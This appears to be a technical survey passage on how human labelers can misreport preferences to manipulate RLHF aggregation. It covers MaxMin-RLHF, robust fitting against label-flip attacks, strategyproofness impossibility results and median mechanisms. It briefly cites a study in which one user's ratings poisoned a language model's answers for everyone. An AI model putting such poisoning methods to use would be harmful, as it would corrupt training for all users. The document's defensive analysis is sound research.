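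MaxMin-RLHF scores each option by the lower of its two rewards. With honest reports, that score is 0.5 for $a$ and 0.375 for $b$, so the method chooses $a$. After the lie, the score drops to 0 for $a$ and stays at 0.375 for $b$, so the method chooses $b$. The liar again gains 1/4, and the second labeler, who is now the worst off, loses 1/8.

The MaxMin calculation assumes that the system always gives the same output. If the system can randomize, as a language model does, MaxMin responds to the false report by giving $b$ only 57% of the time, and the liar gains 1/7. But the first labeler can restore the full gain by reporting (0.4, −1) instead, which makes the reported rewards −0.3 from $a$ and 0.3 from $b$. This labeler then appears worse off than the other whatever the system does, so MaxMin maximizes only this labeler's reported reward and always gives $b$.

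Adding honest labelers doesn't help, because the rule depends only on how the worst-off labeler fares, however many others are better off. Ninety-nine copies of the second labeler would get the same result. In practice, grouping protects honest labelers. Each group in the 60-labeler test had 30 members, so a lone liar would have supplied about a thirtieth of one group's comparisons. The liar in the example stands for a whole group, which a campaign could try to form.

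Another weakness of MaxMin-RLHF is that it needs reward levels to decide who is worst off, while people's comparisons of outputs reveal only differences in reward. In the example, the linear formula sets the levels by giving an output with no features a reward of zero. With a neural reward model, the developer has to set them by some convention, and that convention affects whose interests the system serves.

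### From near the maximum to near zero

A labeler who gains 1/4 may do little harm overall, so Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed a worst case for Pessimistic Social Welfare in which one lie destroys almost all the welfare. The version below has five labelers, feature lists of length at most 1 and a cap of $B=4$ on the length of the weights.

Output $a$ has 0.990 of feature one and nothing else. Output $b$ has 0.1 of feature two and 0.995 of feature three. Four honest labelers put a weight of 1 on feature one. The fifth labeler's true weight is 1 on feature two, but this labeler reports a weight of 4 on feature three, which nobody cares about, and 0 on everything else.

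| | Reward from $a$ | Reward from $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest labelers together | 3.96 | 0 |
| Fifth labeler, truth | 0 | 0.10 |
| Fifth labeler, report | 0 | 3.98 |
| True total | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Reported total | 3.96 | 3.98 |

The method switches from $a$ to $b$, and total welfare falls from 3.96 to 0.10, while the liar gains only 0.10. If $b$ had even less of feature two, the liar would gain less and the others would lose slightly more. A small ε in a strategyproofness guarantee therefore limits how much a labeler can gain by lying, but not how much the lie can harm others.

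The example depends on carefully chosen strengths of preference. Each of the $k-1$ honest labelers has weights of length $B/(k-1)$, here 1, while the liar reports the maximum, $B$. The liar can convey such strong weights just by answering consistently. Someone with the reported weights picks $b$ over $a$ 98% of the time, while each honest labeler picks $a$ only 73% of the time. About 59% of all labels on this pair still favour $a$, so pooled fitting on these labels alone would have kept $a$. Pessimistic Social Welfare is more exposed in this case because it factors in how strongly people care.

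Now suppose that everyone's weights have length $B$. The four honest labelers' total for $a$ rises to 15.84, while the liar's report still adds only 3.98 to $b$. Two honest labelers would total 7.92, so the same lie fails whenever there are three or more labelers in total. The liar could do better by also claiming to dislike feature one, but within the cap this could favour $b$ by at most 5.63. That is enough to overrule five honest labelers with weights of length 1, but not six, and not even two with weights of length 4.

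The paper also defines welfare as the average of the labelers' rewards but adds them up in the proof. In the five-labeler case, average welfare falls from 0.79 to 0.02. About 2.5% of welfare remains whether rewards are averaged or summed, so the conclusion about the approximation ratio holds. The mismatch does invalidate the stated size of the loss, which relies on the best welfare being near $BL$, where $L$ is the maximum length of a feature list. Average welfare can be that high only if every labeler's weights have length close to $B$, and then the lie fails for three or more labelers.

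The cap limits how much a lone liar can lower average welfare; without it, the loss could be arbitrarily large. The method switches from $a$ to $b$ only if the liar's reported preference for $b$ is at least as large as the others' combined preference for $a$. A reported preference between two outputs cannot exceed $2BL$, since their feature lists differ by at most $2L$. So if the liar truly gains from the switch, total welfare falls by at most $2BL$ and average welfare by at most $2BL/k$. With a thousand labelers and the numbers above, the average falls by at most 0.008. A liar can still destroy nearly all the welfare, but only where the best average was already small.

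The evidence against these two methods consists of constructed examples. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found in a laboratory simulation with standard preference training that one ordinary user's ratings could change a 7-billion-parameter model's answers for everyone.

### Fitting methods that tolerate wrong labels

A natural response is to treat lies as bad data and fit the rewards in a way that resists bad data. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, developed an early method of this kind, called R3M. It gives every comparison $i$ its own allowance for error, $\delta_i$:

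$$P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}}) = \sigma\big(r(y_{\text{chosen}})-r(y_{\text{rejected}})+\delta_i\big).$$

Fitting penalizes each allowance by $\lambda|\delta_i|$, so most stay at zero. When a label contradicts the rest of the data, explaining it with an allowance gives a lower total loss than changing the rewards to fit it. A single label's influence on the rewards can be as large as 1 in ordinary fitting, but R3M caps it at $\lambda$.

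We can try R3M on the earlier example of burying, in which two of five labelers falsely claim to prefer C to A so that B wins. If only one of them lies, ordinary fitting ends in a tie, while R3M with $\lambda=0.2$ puts A ahead by 1.45, so the lie fails. If both lie, R3M puts B ahead by 0.54, a larger lead than the 0.31 under ordinary fitting. The two liars supply 40% of the labels on A against C, which is too many for R3M to treat as exceptions.

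Bukharin and colleagues assume that the wrong labels are sparse. Their theorem bounds the squared error of the learned rewards by a constant times

$$\frac{4s}{n}+\frac{C_0\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{n},$$

where $s$ is the number of corrupted labels among $n$ comparisons, $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ is the number of prompt–output combinations and $C_0$ is another constant. More data shrinks the second term. If one of $k$ labelers lies throughout, however, $s$ grows along with $n$ and the first term stays at $4/k$. The theorem also sets $\lambda$ so high that every allowance comes out as zero, which means that the bound holds equally for ordinary fitting. The case for R3M therefore rests on its experiments.

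Those experiments are encouraging for ordinary errors. The researchers trained Llama-2 7B on human comparisons and had Claude 3 judge the results. The model trained with R3M beat its starting version in 64% of dialogues and 62% of summaries. The model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model, did so in 60% and 58%. The researchers also added errors to the comparisons, some at random and some on the clearest ones, but did not simulate labelers who choose their answers to steer the policy.

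Random errors may be a poor guide to deliberate ones. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the reward signal, while the liar in the worst case above reverses the outcome by supplying a fifth of them. Accuracy on the usual test barely changed in Wu's results, so a developer might not notice that much corruption.

More recent methods do consider labels that an attacker chooses. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study DPO for policies that depend on a weighted sum of known features. There, flipping a label shifts the training step by an amount that depends only on how much the features of the two outputs differ. A developer can calculate this amount before training and delete the $K$ comparisons with the largest possible effect, without knowing which labels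 are false. The remaining disturbance is provably small if the attacker flipped at most $K$ of the $N$ labels and $K/N$ is small.

For one consistent liar among five labelers, $K$ would have to be about a fifth of the data. The developer would then delete a fifth of the comparisons, including many honest ones, and those with the largest feature differences are often the most informative. The general bound on the disturbance would be $1.3\beta$, where $\beta$ is again the penalty strength. This guarantees very little, because no training gradient in this setting can exceed $2\beta$. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the deletion also distorts the result when nobody has lied.

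The same problem occurs when labels arrive during training. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) proves a bound on the total loss over all rounds that includes a term proportional to the number of flipped labels. If a labeler lies in a fixed share of rounds, that term grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the bound on the average loss per round never falls to zero.

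*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a reliability between 0 and 1. A value of 1/2 makes the label uninformative, and a lower value reverses the preference. Because the method rates comparisons rather than labelers, it may not help against a labeler whose false answers are consistent with each other.

R3M and the methods that followed it also measure error against one correct set of preferences, which divided groups do not have. As in the burying example, sincere labelers can give the same answers as liars, so a method that discounts the liars will also discount the sincere labelers. Under robust fitting, labelers still have a reason to lie whenever a moderate lie passes as honest disagreement. An and Du therefore treat strategic feedback as a design problem, in which the developer has to choose the incentives, the comparisons people see and the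 aggregation rule with manipulation in mind.

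## Why a fully strategyproof rule can lose almost all the welfare

Labelers can sometimes gain by lying under pooled fitting, Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF. A developer could instead insist on a strategyproof method, under which lying never helps a labeler. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that, with $k$ labelers, any such method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case. They derive the bound from a theorem about elections.

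### Elections with three or more candidates

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It covers rules that collect a ranking of the candidates from every voter and pick one winner without using chance. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the candidates who can win.

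Suppose seven people choose between A, B and C by naming a favourite, and ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet. Three people name A and three name B. The seventh prefers C to B and B to A. If this person honestly names C, A wins the tie, so they do better by naming B, which then wins by four votes to three.

A runoff fixes this case, but people can still gain by lying in others. The rule drops the option with the fewest first places and holds a majority vote between the other two, so the seventh person can safely put C first. Now suppose there are nine people. Four rank the options A, B, C and three rank them C, B, A. One ranks them B, A, C and one B, C, A. With honest ballots, the rule drops B, and A beats C by five to four. If one of C's supporters puts B first, the rule drops C instead, and B beats A by five to four. That supporter prefers B to A, and so gets a better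 result by lying.

The theorem implies that further fixes of this kind will also fail. No one can gain by lying if the group removes one option in advance and takes a majority vote on the other two, or lets one person decide.

A reward model ranks all the outputs instead of naming one winner, but the same problem arises. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves that no rule for combining many rankings into one can be strategyproof if it treats all voters equally and puts $x$ above $y$ whenever every voter does. The result holds for five or more alternatives and an even number of voters, and for four alternatives if the number of voters is a multiple of four. The proof uses a computer search to settle two small cases and extends them by induction.

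### From an election to a training problem

Theorem 3.5 of Kleine Buening and colleagues shows that any strategyproof method has a worst-case welfare shortfall of at least $(k-1)/k$. Corollary 3.6 restates this as an approximation ratio of at most $1/k$. For methods that always give a single output, the proof converts every election into a training problem.

Each candidate becomes an output with its own feature, so a labeler's weights are their rewards for the outputs. Each voter becomes a labeler who values their first choice at 1, their second at $1-\delta$, and the candidate in place $j$, from third place down, at $\delta(m-j)$, where $m$ is the number of candidates and $\delta$ is tiny. With four candidates and $\delta=0.01$, the rewards are 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.

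We can now turn any training method into a voting rule by translating the ballots into rewards, running the method and electing the candidate that corresponds to its output. If a voter could gain by submitting a false ranking, the corresponding labeler could gain by reporting the weights that match that ranking. So a strategyproof method yields a strategyproof voting rule, which must be a dictatorship or have at most two possible winners.

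Suppose the rule is a dictatorship and there are ten labelers. The dictator slightly prefers A to B, while the other nine rank B first and A last.

| | Reward from A | Reward from B |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator | 1 | 0.99 |
| The nine others together | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 1 | 9.99 |

The method chooses A, which gives an average welfare of 0.1, about 10% of the best possible 0.999. The loss is about 0.9, which is $(k-1)/k$ for $k=10$ labelers. With a thousand labelers, the dictator's favourite would give only 0.1% of the best welfare.

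If only two outputs can ever win, all ten labelers may rank two other outputs above them. Each possible winner is then worth at most 0.01 to each labeler, so the method achieves about 1% of the best welfare.

More comparisons would not reduce these losses. Even with everyone's exact rewards as input, the method may still have to leave most of them unused, because using them would give somebody a reason to lie.

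### When the method uses chance

Language models choose their outputs at random, so the theorem also has to cover lotteries. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, extended his earlier result to rules that turn rankings into probabilities. One of his examples picks a ballot at random and elects its first choice, and another picks two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them. He called a rule unilateral if only one voter's ballot can affect the outcome, and duple if only two fixed candidates can win. He proved that every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of unilateral and duple rules.

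Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this to an election with one private favourite for each labeler and a long list of further outputs. If the list has 100 outputs, the duple rules in the mixture must give at least one of them a probability of 2% or less. They make that output the compromise, which every labeler ranks second. They treat the rest of the mixture as dictatorships, which never choose the compromise because it is nobody's favourite. With ten labelers, the compromise is worth almost 10 in total and every other output about 1, so the method gets about $0.02\times10+0.98\times1\approx1.2$, or 12% of the optimum. This share falls towards 10% as the list grows.

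However, a unilateral rule need not be a dictatorship. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) gives the example of a rule that tosses a coin between one fixed voter's top two candidates. That voter cannot gain by lying. If we first draw the voter at random, the rule is still strategyproof, and in the election above it chooses the compromise half the time and achieves 5.5 out of 10, far more than the proof allows. Gibbard's mixture contains only dictatorships if the rule never elects a candidate whom everyone ranks below some other candidate, but the proof does not assume this. The coin-toss rule does badly in a different election, in which each labeler has two private favourites and the compromise comes third with almost the same reward.

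The other difficulty is harder to repair. If a rule doesn't use chance, a voter's ranking is enough to tell whether they would gain by lying. If it uses lotteries, it also matters how much they like each option. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) illustrates this with three voters who rank the candidates a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Suppose a rule gives each candidate a one-third chance of winning, but elects b for certain if the first voter swaps a and b in their reported ranking.

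| The first voter's rewards for a, b, c | Expected reward if honest | Reward after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 0 | 1.67 | 2 |

Both sets of rewards fit the same ranking, but only a voter with the rewards in the second row gains from the lie. Gibbard's 1977 theorem requires that no voter gains by lying, whatever rewards produced their ranking. The construction by Kleine Buening and colleagues assigns only one set of rewards to each ranking, so it establishes much less than the theorem requires.

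This weaker kind of truthfulness allows rules that Gibbard's theorem excludes. Lederer considers a rule for three candidates that elects whoever beats both rivals in head-to-head majority votes and gives all three equal chances if nobody does. If every voter values their middle candidate exactly halfway between the other two, nobody can gain by lying, even though the rule is not a mixture of unilateral and duple rules. The rule does not contradict the bound, because the labelers in the proof value their second choice almost as highly as their first, and such voters would gain by lying.

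Lederer also has a result about voters who are nearly indifferent between their top two candidates. If a rule is truthful for these voters and never elects a candidate whom everyone ranks below the same other candidate, it cannot guarantee a candidate with $\ell$ of the $n$ first places much more than an $\ell/n$ chance of winning. This suggests that the proof's approach is right, but it does not supply the missing step, because the compromise has no first places.

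A strategyproof training method must be truthful for all weights, not only those in the construction. But it may respond differently to two labelers with the same ranking and different weights, whereas the 1977 theorem covers only rules whose only input is rankings. The proof cites Gibbard (1978), *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, which lets voters express more than a ranking but allows each of them only finitely many strategies. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen stress that the argument depends on that limit, but a labeler can report infinitely many different weights.

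No more general theorem is available to use instead. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that explicitly characterising strategyproof rules for people who maximise expected reward is a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a finite list of options. So the published proof, as it stands, does not work for methods that use chance.

### The same bound without the voting theorem

The $1/k$ bound still holds for lotteries. Fotakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2015) state in *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* that no truthful lottery over $m$ outcomes can guarantee more than $1/m$ of the best welfare when people may attach any non-negative rewards to the outcomes. We can derive the bound for $k$ labelers from a fact that Wojtowicz and colleagues express in terms of menus. Under a strategyproof rule, the other labelers' reports fix a menu of possible results for each labeler, and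 the system always delivers that labeler's favourite item from it.

Suppose there are ten labelers and ten outputs, and each labeler values a different output and nothing else. Whether a labeler's weight on that output is 0.01 or 1, they prefer the menu item that makes it most likely. The output's probability therefore can't depend on the size of the weight. If it did, a labeler whose true weight led to a lower probability would report the other weight instead.

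Now let all ten weights be 0.01. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one output has a chance of 10% or less. Raise the weight of the labeler who wants that output to 1 and leave the others alone. Always giving this output would now be worth 1 in total, but its probability is still at most 10%, so the method achieves at most

$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.01=0.109.$$

That is about 11% of the best welfare, and the figure approaches 10% as the starting weights shrink. The same argument gives $1/k$ for $k$ labelers. It doesn't require rankings or accurate estimates, and it also holds when labelers answer with Bradley–Terry noise.

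Corollary 3.6 therefore holds for randomized methods. This argument gives the shortfall of $(k-1)/k$ in Theorem 3.5 only if weights can be as large as $k$, since otherwise one labeler's reward adds too little to the average. With a lower cap, the method still loses most of the available welfare by the same argument, but the loss may be smaller than $(k-1)/k$.

Methods that don't use chance do even worse than $1/k$. They give each output a probability of 0 or 1, so nine of the ten labelers get nothing they value. If the weight of one of these nine rises to 1, the method achieves only 0.01 out of a possible 1. Smaller starting weights bring this share arbitrarily close to zero, even with only two labelers. For lotteries, $1/k$ is the exact limit when rewards cannot be negative, because picking one labeler at random and following their wishes always achieves at least that much.

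### Which assumptions can change

The bound describes the worst case over all possible preferences, and many populations lose far less. In the earlier medical example, making Tom the dictator would give the best possible welfare, and making Ines the dictator would give two thirds of it. The theorem shows that no strategyproof method can guarantee a good result for every population, but it does not predict the loss for an actual group of labelers.

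Much of the loss comes from allowing one person to care a hundred times as much as another. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen rescale everyone's rewards to run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. With three options, they construct a truthful lottery that guarantees more than 66% of the best rescaled welfare, however many people take part. Part of this improvement comes from the rescaling itself, which treats everyone as having the same amount at stake. The guarantee also weakens as the number of options $m$ grows, and a language model can choose among vastly more than three answers. For lotteries that use only rankings, the guarantee can't be better than a constant times $m^{-2/3}$, so with a thousand times as many options this ceiling is a hundred times lower.

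The proof from voting also assumes that labelers can rank the outputs in any order. If preferences depend on a few features and the policy can adjust each feature independently, some rankings of the possible policies become impossible. Under suitable conditions, taking the median of the reports for each feature is then strategyproof without making anyone a dictator.

Allowing small gains from lying does not by itself remove the problem. In the example with ten outputs, suppose the method is ε-strategyproof with ε = 0.0001. A labeler with a weight of 0.01 can then gain at most 0.0001 by reporting a weight of 1, so the lie can raise the probability of their output by at most one percentage point. The method can therefore achieve at most 12% of the best welfare instead of 11%. A small ε helps only when combined with some restriction on preferences or outcomes.

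One can also require truthfulness from only some people. One of Lederer's rules elects a candidate for certain if all voters but one name it as their favourite, and otherwise elects the favourite of a randomly drawn voter. A voter gains nothing by lying if they value their second choice no more than halfway between their worst and their best. A voter who likes their top two almost equally may do better by naming their second choice when that vote would make it certain to win, because this avoids the risk of something worse. Under the capped method of Kim and colleagues, a group that cares only about its favourite output does best to name it truthfully, though it may still gain by misreporting the rest of its ranking.

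If labelers value outputs in money, a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme can choose the policy with the highest welfare and still make honesty optimal, by charging each person for the loss their report causes to others. Ines gained 0.3 earlier by exaggerating until the system gave A, but under this scheme she would have to pay 1.4, the amount Tom loses. Tom would have to pay 0.3 even if he were honest, because his report moves the system away from what Ines prefers. Developers normally pay labelers for their work, and Kleine Buening and colleagues think payment schemes are often impractical.

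Fotakis and colleagues replace payments with spot checks. Their simplest method draws an outcome with probability proportional to a high power of its total reported reward, then verifies the reports of a few people who influenced the draw. If someone lied, the method discards that person's report and starts again, with no other penalty. To get within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the best welfare with $m$ outcomes, it needs to check at most about $\ln m/\varepsilon$ people, regardless of how many took part. For 1,000 outcomes and 90% of the best welfare, that is about 70 checks. Honesty is almost optimal under this method, and variants make it exactly optimal. The method is meant for facts such as a home address, which a public office can confirm with a certificate. There is no such record of a labeler's taste in chatbot answers, so spot checks suit questions that have a correct answer better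 than questions of preference.

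## Taking the median of the reports in each dimension

The $1/k$ bound holds because labelers may have any preferences. A developer can do much better if every labeler has an ideal outcome and prefers results closer to it. If the developer then takes the median of the reported ideals, each labeler does best by reporting honestly. The economist Duncan Black showed this in 1948 for outcomes on a single line, such as political candidates arranged from left to right, as Weymark (2011) recounts in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*.

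### Mean and median on a line

Suppose five labelers say how cautious a system should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10. The mean is 5. The labeler at 7 can raise it to 5.6 by reporting 10. If the scale had no upper end, that labeler could raise the mean to 7 by reporting 17. If everyone below 5 reports 0 and everyone above 5 reports 10, the mean becomes 4 and depends only on how many people were on each side of 5.

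The median of the honest answers is 4. The labeler at 7 wants a higher result, but any report above 4 leaves the median unchanged, and a report below 4 lowers it. Similarly, the labelers at 1 and 3 want a lower result but can only leave the median unchanged or raise it. The labeler at 4 already has the ideal result. The median also has the smallest total distance to the five answers, 13 compared with 14 for the mean.

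This argument requires only that preferences be single-peaked, which means that on each side of a labeler's ideal, results get worse the further away they are. A labeler can still mind a result that is 2 too high more than one that is 2 too low, or the reverse. But if the labeler at 7 dislikes half-hearted caution and prefers 3 to 4, their preferences aren't single-peaked, and they can gain by reporting 0, which moves the median from 4 to 3.

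When the number of labelers is even, the median is usually computed by averaging the two middle reports, but this again gives labelers a reason to lie. If two labelers have ideals of 0 and 1, truthful reports average to 1/2, and the first labeler can get 0 by reporting −1. Always taking the lower of the two middle reports avoids this.

### Moulin's theorem and phantom reports

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out which other rules are strategyproof on a line. He assumed that labelers have single-peaked preferences and report only their ideals. He also required the rule to treat all labelers alike and to be efficient, which means that it never picks a result if everyone would prefer some other one. Such a rule is strategyproof if and only if it has the form

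$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\operatorname{med}(x_1,\dots,x_n,\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{n-1}),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the reported ideals and $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{n-1}$ are numbers that the developer fixes in advance. These numbers work like the reports of people who always give the same answer, so Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, called them phantom voters. There is one phantom fewer than there are labelers, so the total is always odd and the result always lies between the lowest and the highest real report.

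With five labelers there are four phantoms. The table shows what different phantoms do to the reports 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10.

| Phantoms | Result | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 4 | Picks the ordinary median |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | Picks the lowest report |
| 0, 10, 10, 10 | 7 | Picks the second-highest report |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Keeps 5 unless all reports lie on the same side of it |

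The last row shows how a developer could build in a default without giving anyone a reason to lie. If the developer gives up efficiency, the formula allows $n+1$ phantoms. Six phantoms at 5 outnumber the five labelers, so the median is always 5. Weymark also covers rules that treat labelers differently. Such a rule may need one fixed number for every subset of labelers, or 32 numbers for five people.

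Border and Jordan explain why the family is so narrow. They studied people who want the result as close as possible to their ideal, and rules that pick the reported value whenever all reports agree. They proved that any such strategyproof rule is "uncompromising", meaning that a labeler whose ideal lies above the result can report any other number above the result without changing it. A mean violates this because a more extreme report always moves it.

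On a line, these rules also resist coordinated misreporting. If everyone in a group wants a higher result, their ideals are all above the current one, and they cannot raise it by reporting still higher numbers. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, note that with single-peaked preferences every strategyproof rule on a line is group-strategyproof, but that this need not hold for other preferences.

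Real preferences may not be exactly single-peaked. In *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, Yoshimura (2026) works out how many of the other reports a labeler must then know to find a lie that might help and cannot hurt. On a scale with finitely many steps, the minimum is the number of phantoms at the lowest step or the number at the highest step, whichever is smaller, plus one. With five labelers, the ordinary median has two phantoms at each end, so a labeler must know at least three of the other four reports. With all four phantoms at 5, knowing one report can be enough. By this measure, the ordinary median is the safest rule in Moulin's family, at least for an odd number of labelers.

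### Several dimensions

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the reports separately in each dimension. If three labelers report ideal levels of detail and caution of (2, 9), (5, 1) and (8, 4), the median is 5 for detail and 4 for caution.

Nobody can gain by lying. When the other two reports are (5, 1) and (8, 4), the first labeler can move the result to any point in the box where detail runs from 5 to 8 and caution from 1 to 4, but to no point outside it. An honest report of (2, 9) gives (5, 4), the point in the box closest to (2, 9). That point is best for the first labeler even if they care far more about detail than caution, because it has the best available level of each.

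The argument fails if a labeler's ideal level of one feature depends on the level of the other. Suppose a labeler's loss from a result $(x,y)$ is $x^2+y^2+xy$. The labeler's ideal is (0, 0), but too much of $x$ is less annoying when $y$ is low. If the other reports are (1, −1) and (1, 1), an honest report gives the result (1, 0), with a loss of 1. Reporting (0, −1/2) instead gives (1, −1/2), with a loss of 0.75. Border and Jordan proved that if even small interactions of this kind are allowed, the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimous agreement are dictatorships.

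Kim and Roush proved a converse for two dimensions in *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions* (1984). If people care only about how close the result is to their ideal, every strategyproof rule that treats them alike and responds continuously to their reports is a coordinate-wise median with phantoms, in some coordinate system. Goel and Hann-Caruthers collect sharper versions for an odd number of people in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020). If the rule must also be efficient, it is a coordinate-wise median without phantoms, and only the direction of the axes can vary.

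The choice of axes can change the result a lot. With ideals at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), taking medians along the usual axes gives (0, 0). If the developer first turns the axes by 45 degrees, the result is (1/2, 1/2). Both versions are strategyproof as long as the developer chooses the axes before seeing the reports. Features such as detail and caution provide an obvious choice of axes, but a neural network's internal features may not.

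It took much longer to extend the converse beyond the plane. Earlier theorems for many dimensions allowed two people with the same ideal point to care differently about the various dimensions, and this extra variety is what forced the rule to treat the dimensions separately. Plain distance gives no axis a special role. Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, nevertheless proved a "rigidity theorem" for any finite number of dimensions. It covers rules that use no randomness and meet these conditions:

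- The rule is strategyproof for people who want the result close to their ideal point.
- Swapping two people's reports does not change the result.
- If all reports agree, the rule picks that point.
- If every report moves by the same amount in the same direction, so does the result.
- Once the other reports are fixed, one person can move the result only within a limited region.

Every such rule sorts the reports along each axis of one fixed set of perpendicular axes and picks the report at a fixed rank, never the lowest or the highest. With three people, the rule must pick the median. With five, it might pick the second-lowest report on detail and the median on caution. The fourth condition excludes phantoms tied to a particular location, like those at 5 in the table. The last condition excludes picking the lowest report, since one person could then lower the result without limit.

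Kim and Roush assumed continuity, but Jia doesn't need to, because it follows from strategyproofness and the third condition. The proof uses the original rule to construct a smaller rule for two fewer people. It shows that the results each person can reach under the smaller rule form a box, that all these boxes share the same axes, and that the original rule must use those axes too.

### The geometric median

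Another way to extend the median to several dimensions is to pick the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports:

$$\operatorname{GM}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\arg\min_z\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert z-x_i\rVert.$$

The geometric median is the point where the forces balance if every person pulls the result towards their own report with the same strength, however far away that report is. On a line with an odd number of reports, it is the ordinary median.

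The geometric median lies within the convex hull of the reports, which for three reports is the triangle between them. If it were outside the hull, some plane through it would have all the reports on one side. Every person would then pull it towards that side, so the forces could not cancel.

The coordinate-wise median can fall outside the convex hull of the reports. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* gives the example of three people who report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), while the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If each person was dividing one unit of emphasis among three features, the coordinate-wise median gives no emphasis to any feature. It can also add up to more than each person's total. If three people each divide two units as (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (1, 1, 1), which adds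 up to three. This fits the warning in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) that the coordinate-wise median may break a budget limit.

In the first example, everyone would prefer the geometric median, which is 0.82 from each report, to the coordinate-wise median, which is 1 away. Any result outside the hull can be improved for everyone in this way, because moving it to the nearest point of the hull brings it closer to every report. Kim and Roush found that in three or more dimensions, no rule of the kind they studied is efficient, meaning that it never gives a result that can be improved for everyone. So a developer who wants a strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike has to accept that its result will sometimes be outside the hull.

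The geometric median avoids this defect but isn't strategyproof. Suppose one person reports (0, 0), another reports a point very far to the right, and a third has the ideal (0, 3.46). If the third person reports honestly, the geometric median is near (1, 1.73), at a distance of 2 from their ideal. If they report (0, 5.20) instead, it moves to about (1.5, 2.60), which is only 1.73 away. Exaggerating changes the direction of the third person's pull on the median but not its strength.

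*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues) measures what a person can gain by lying as a ratio: the distance from their ideal to the geometric median after an honest report, divided by the distance after their best lie. The paper proves that no finite limit on this ratio holds for all possible reports, though the largest gains require an ideal at a very particular location. It also proves that if many other people's reports come independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, the ratio is very likely to stay below about $1+\alpha$. The size of $\alpha$ depends on how evenly the average distance to the reports curves around its minimum. It is zero if the curvature is equal in all directions, and at least 0.25 if the curvature in one direction is four times that in another.

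So the geometric median may be nearly strategyproof in a large population whose opinions vary about equally in every direction. It is less safe if people are polarised along one dimension. The best false report then tends to be closer to that dimension, and once some people lie this way, the reports become even more polarised and others gain more from doing the same. El-Mhamdi and colleagues worry that the result would eventually depend only on the most divisive dimension. They simulated 500,000 reports in two dimensions, with 1% of the voting power held by liars who shared one target, and the possible gain from lying increased as the reports became more unequally spread. Under the coordinate-wise median, people never gain from lying this way, whatever the distribution of reports.

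### The price in distance

The geometric median minimizes total distance, so comparing it with the coordinate-wise median shows how much total distance increases in exchange for strategyproofness. Researchers usually describe this as a facility location problem, in which a town must choose where to build something that everyone wants nearby.

On a line, the median costs nothing. In the plane, *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under $L_p$-norm Social Cost* (2026) gives a simple bad case with half the people at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1). If the rule takes the lower of the two middle values, the result is (0, 0), which is 1 away from everybody. The point halfway between the two groups is only 0.71 away, so the approximation ratio is $\sqrt2$, about 1.41, and no case in the plane is worse. For an odd number $n$ of people, Goel and Hann-Caruthers proved that the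 worst ratio is exactly

$$\sqrt2\,\frac{\sqrt{n^2+1}}{n+1},$$

which is 1.12 for three people and 1.40 for 101.

In higher dimensions, the best known guarantee was long $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 100 features, this allowed a total distance ten times the minimum. Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in $\mathbb{R}^d$*, replaced it with a constant. However many people and dimensions there are, the coordinate-wise median's total distance is at most

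$$\sqrt{6\sqrt3-8}\approx1.55$$

times the minimum. They also constructed examples whose ratios approach this number as the number of dimensions grows, so nobody can lower the constant for this rule.

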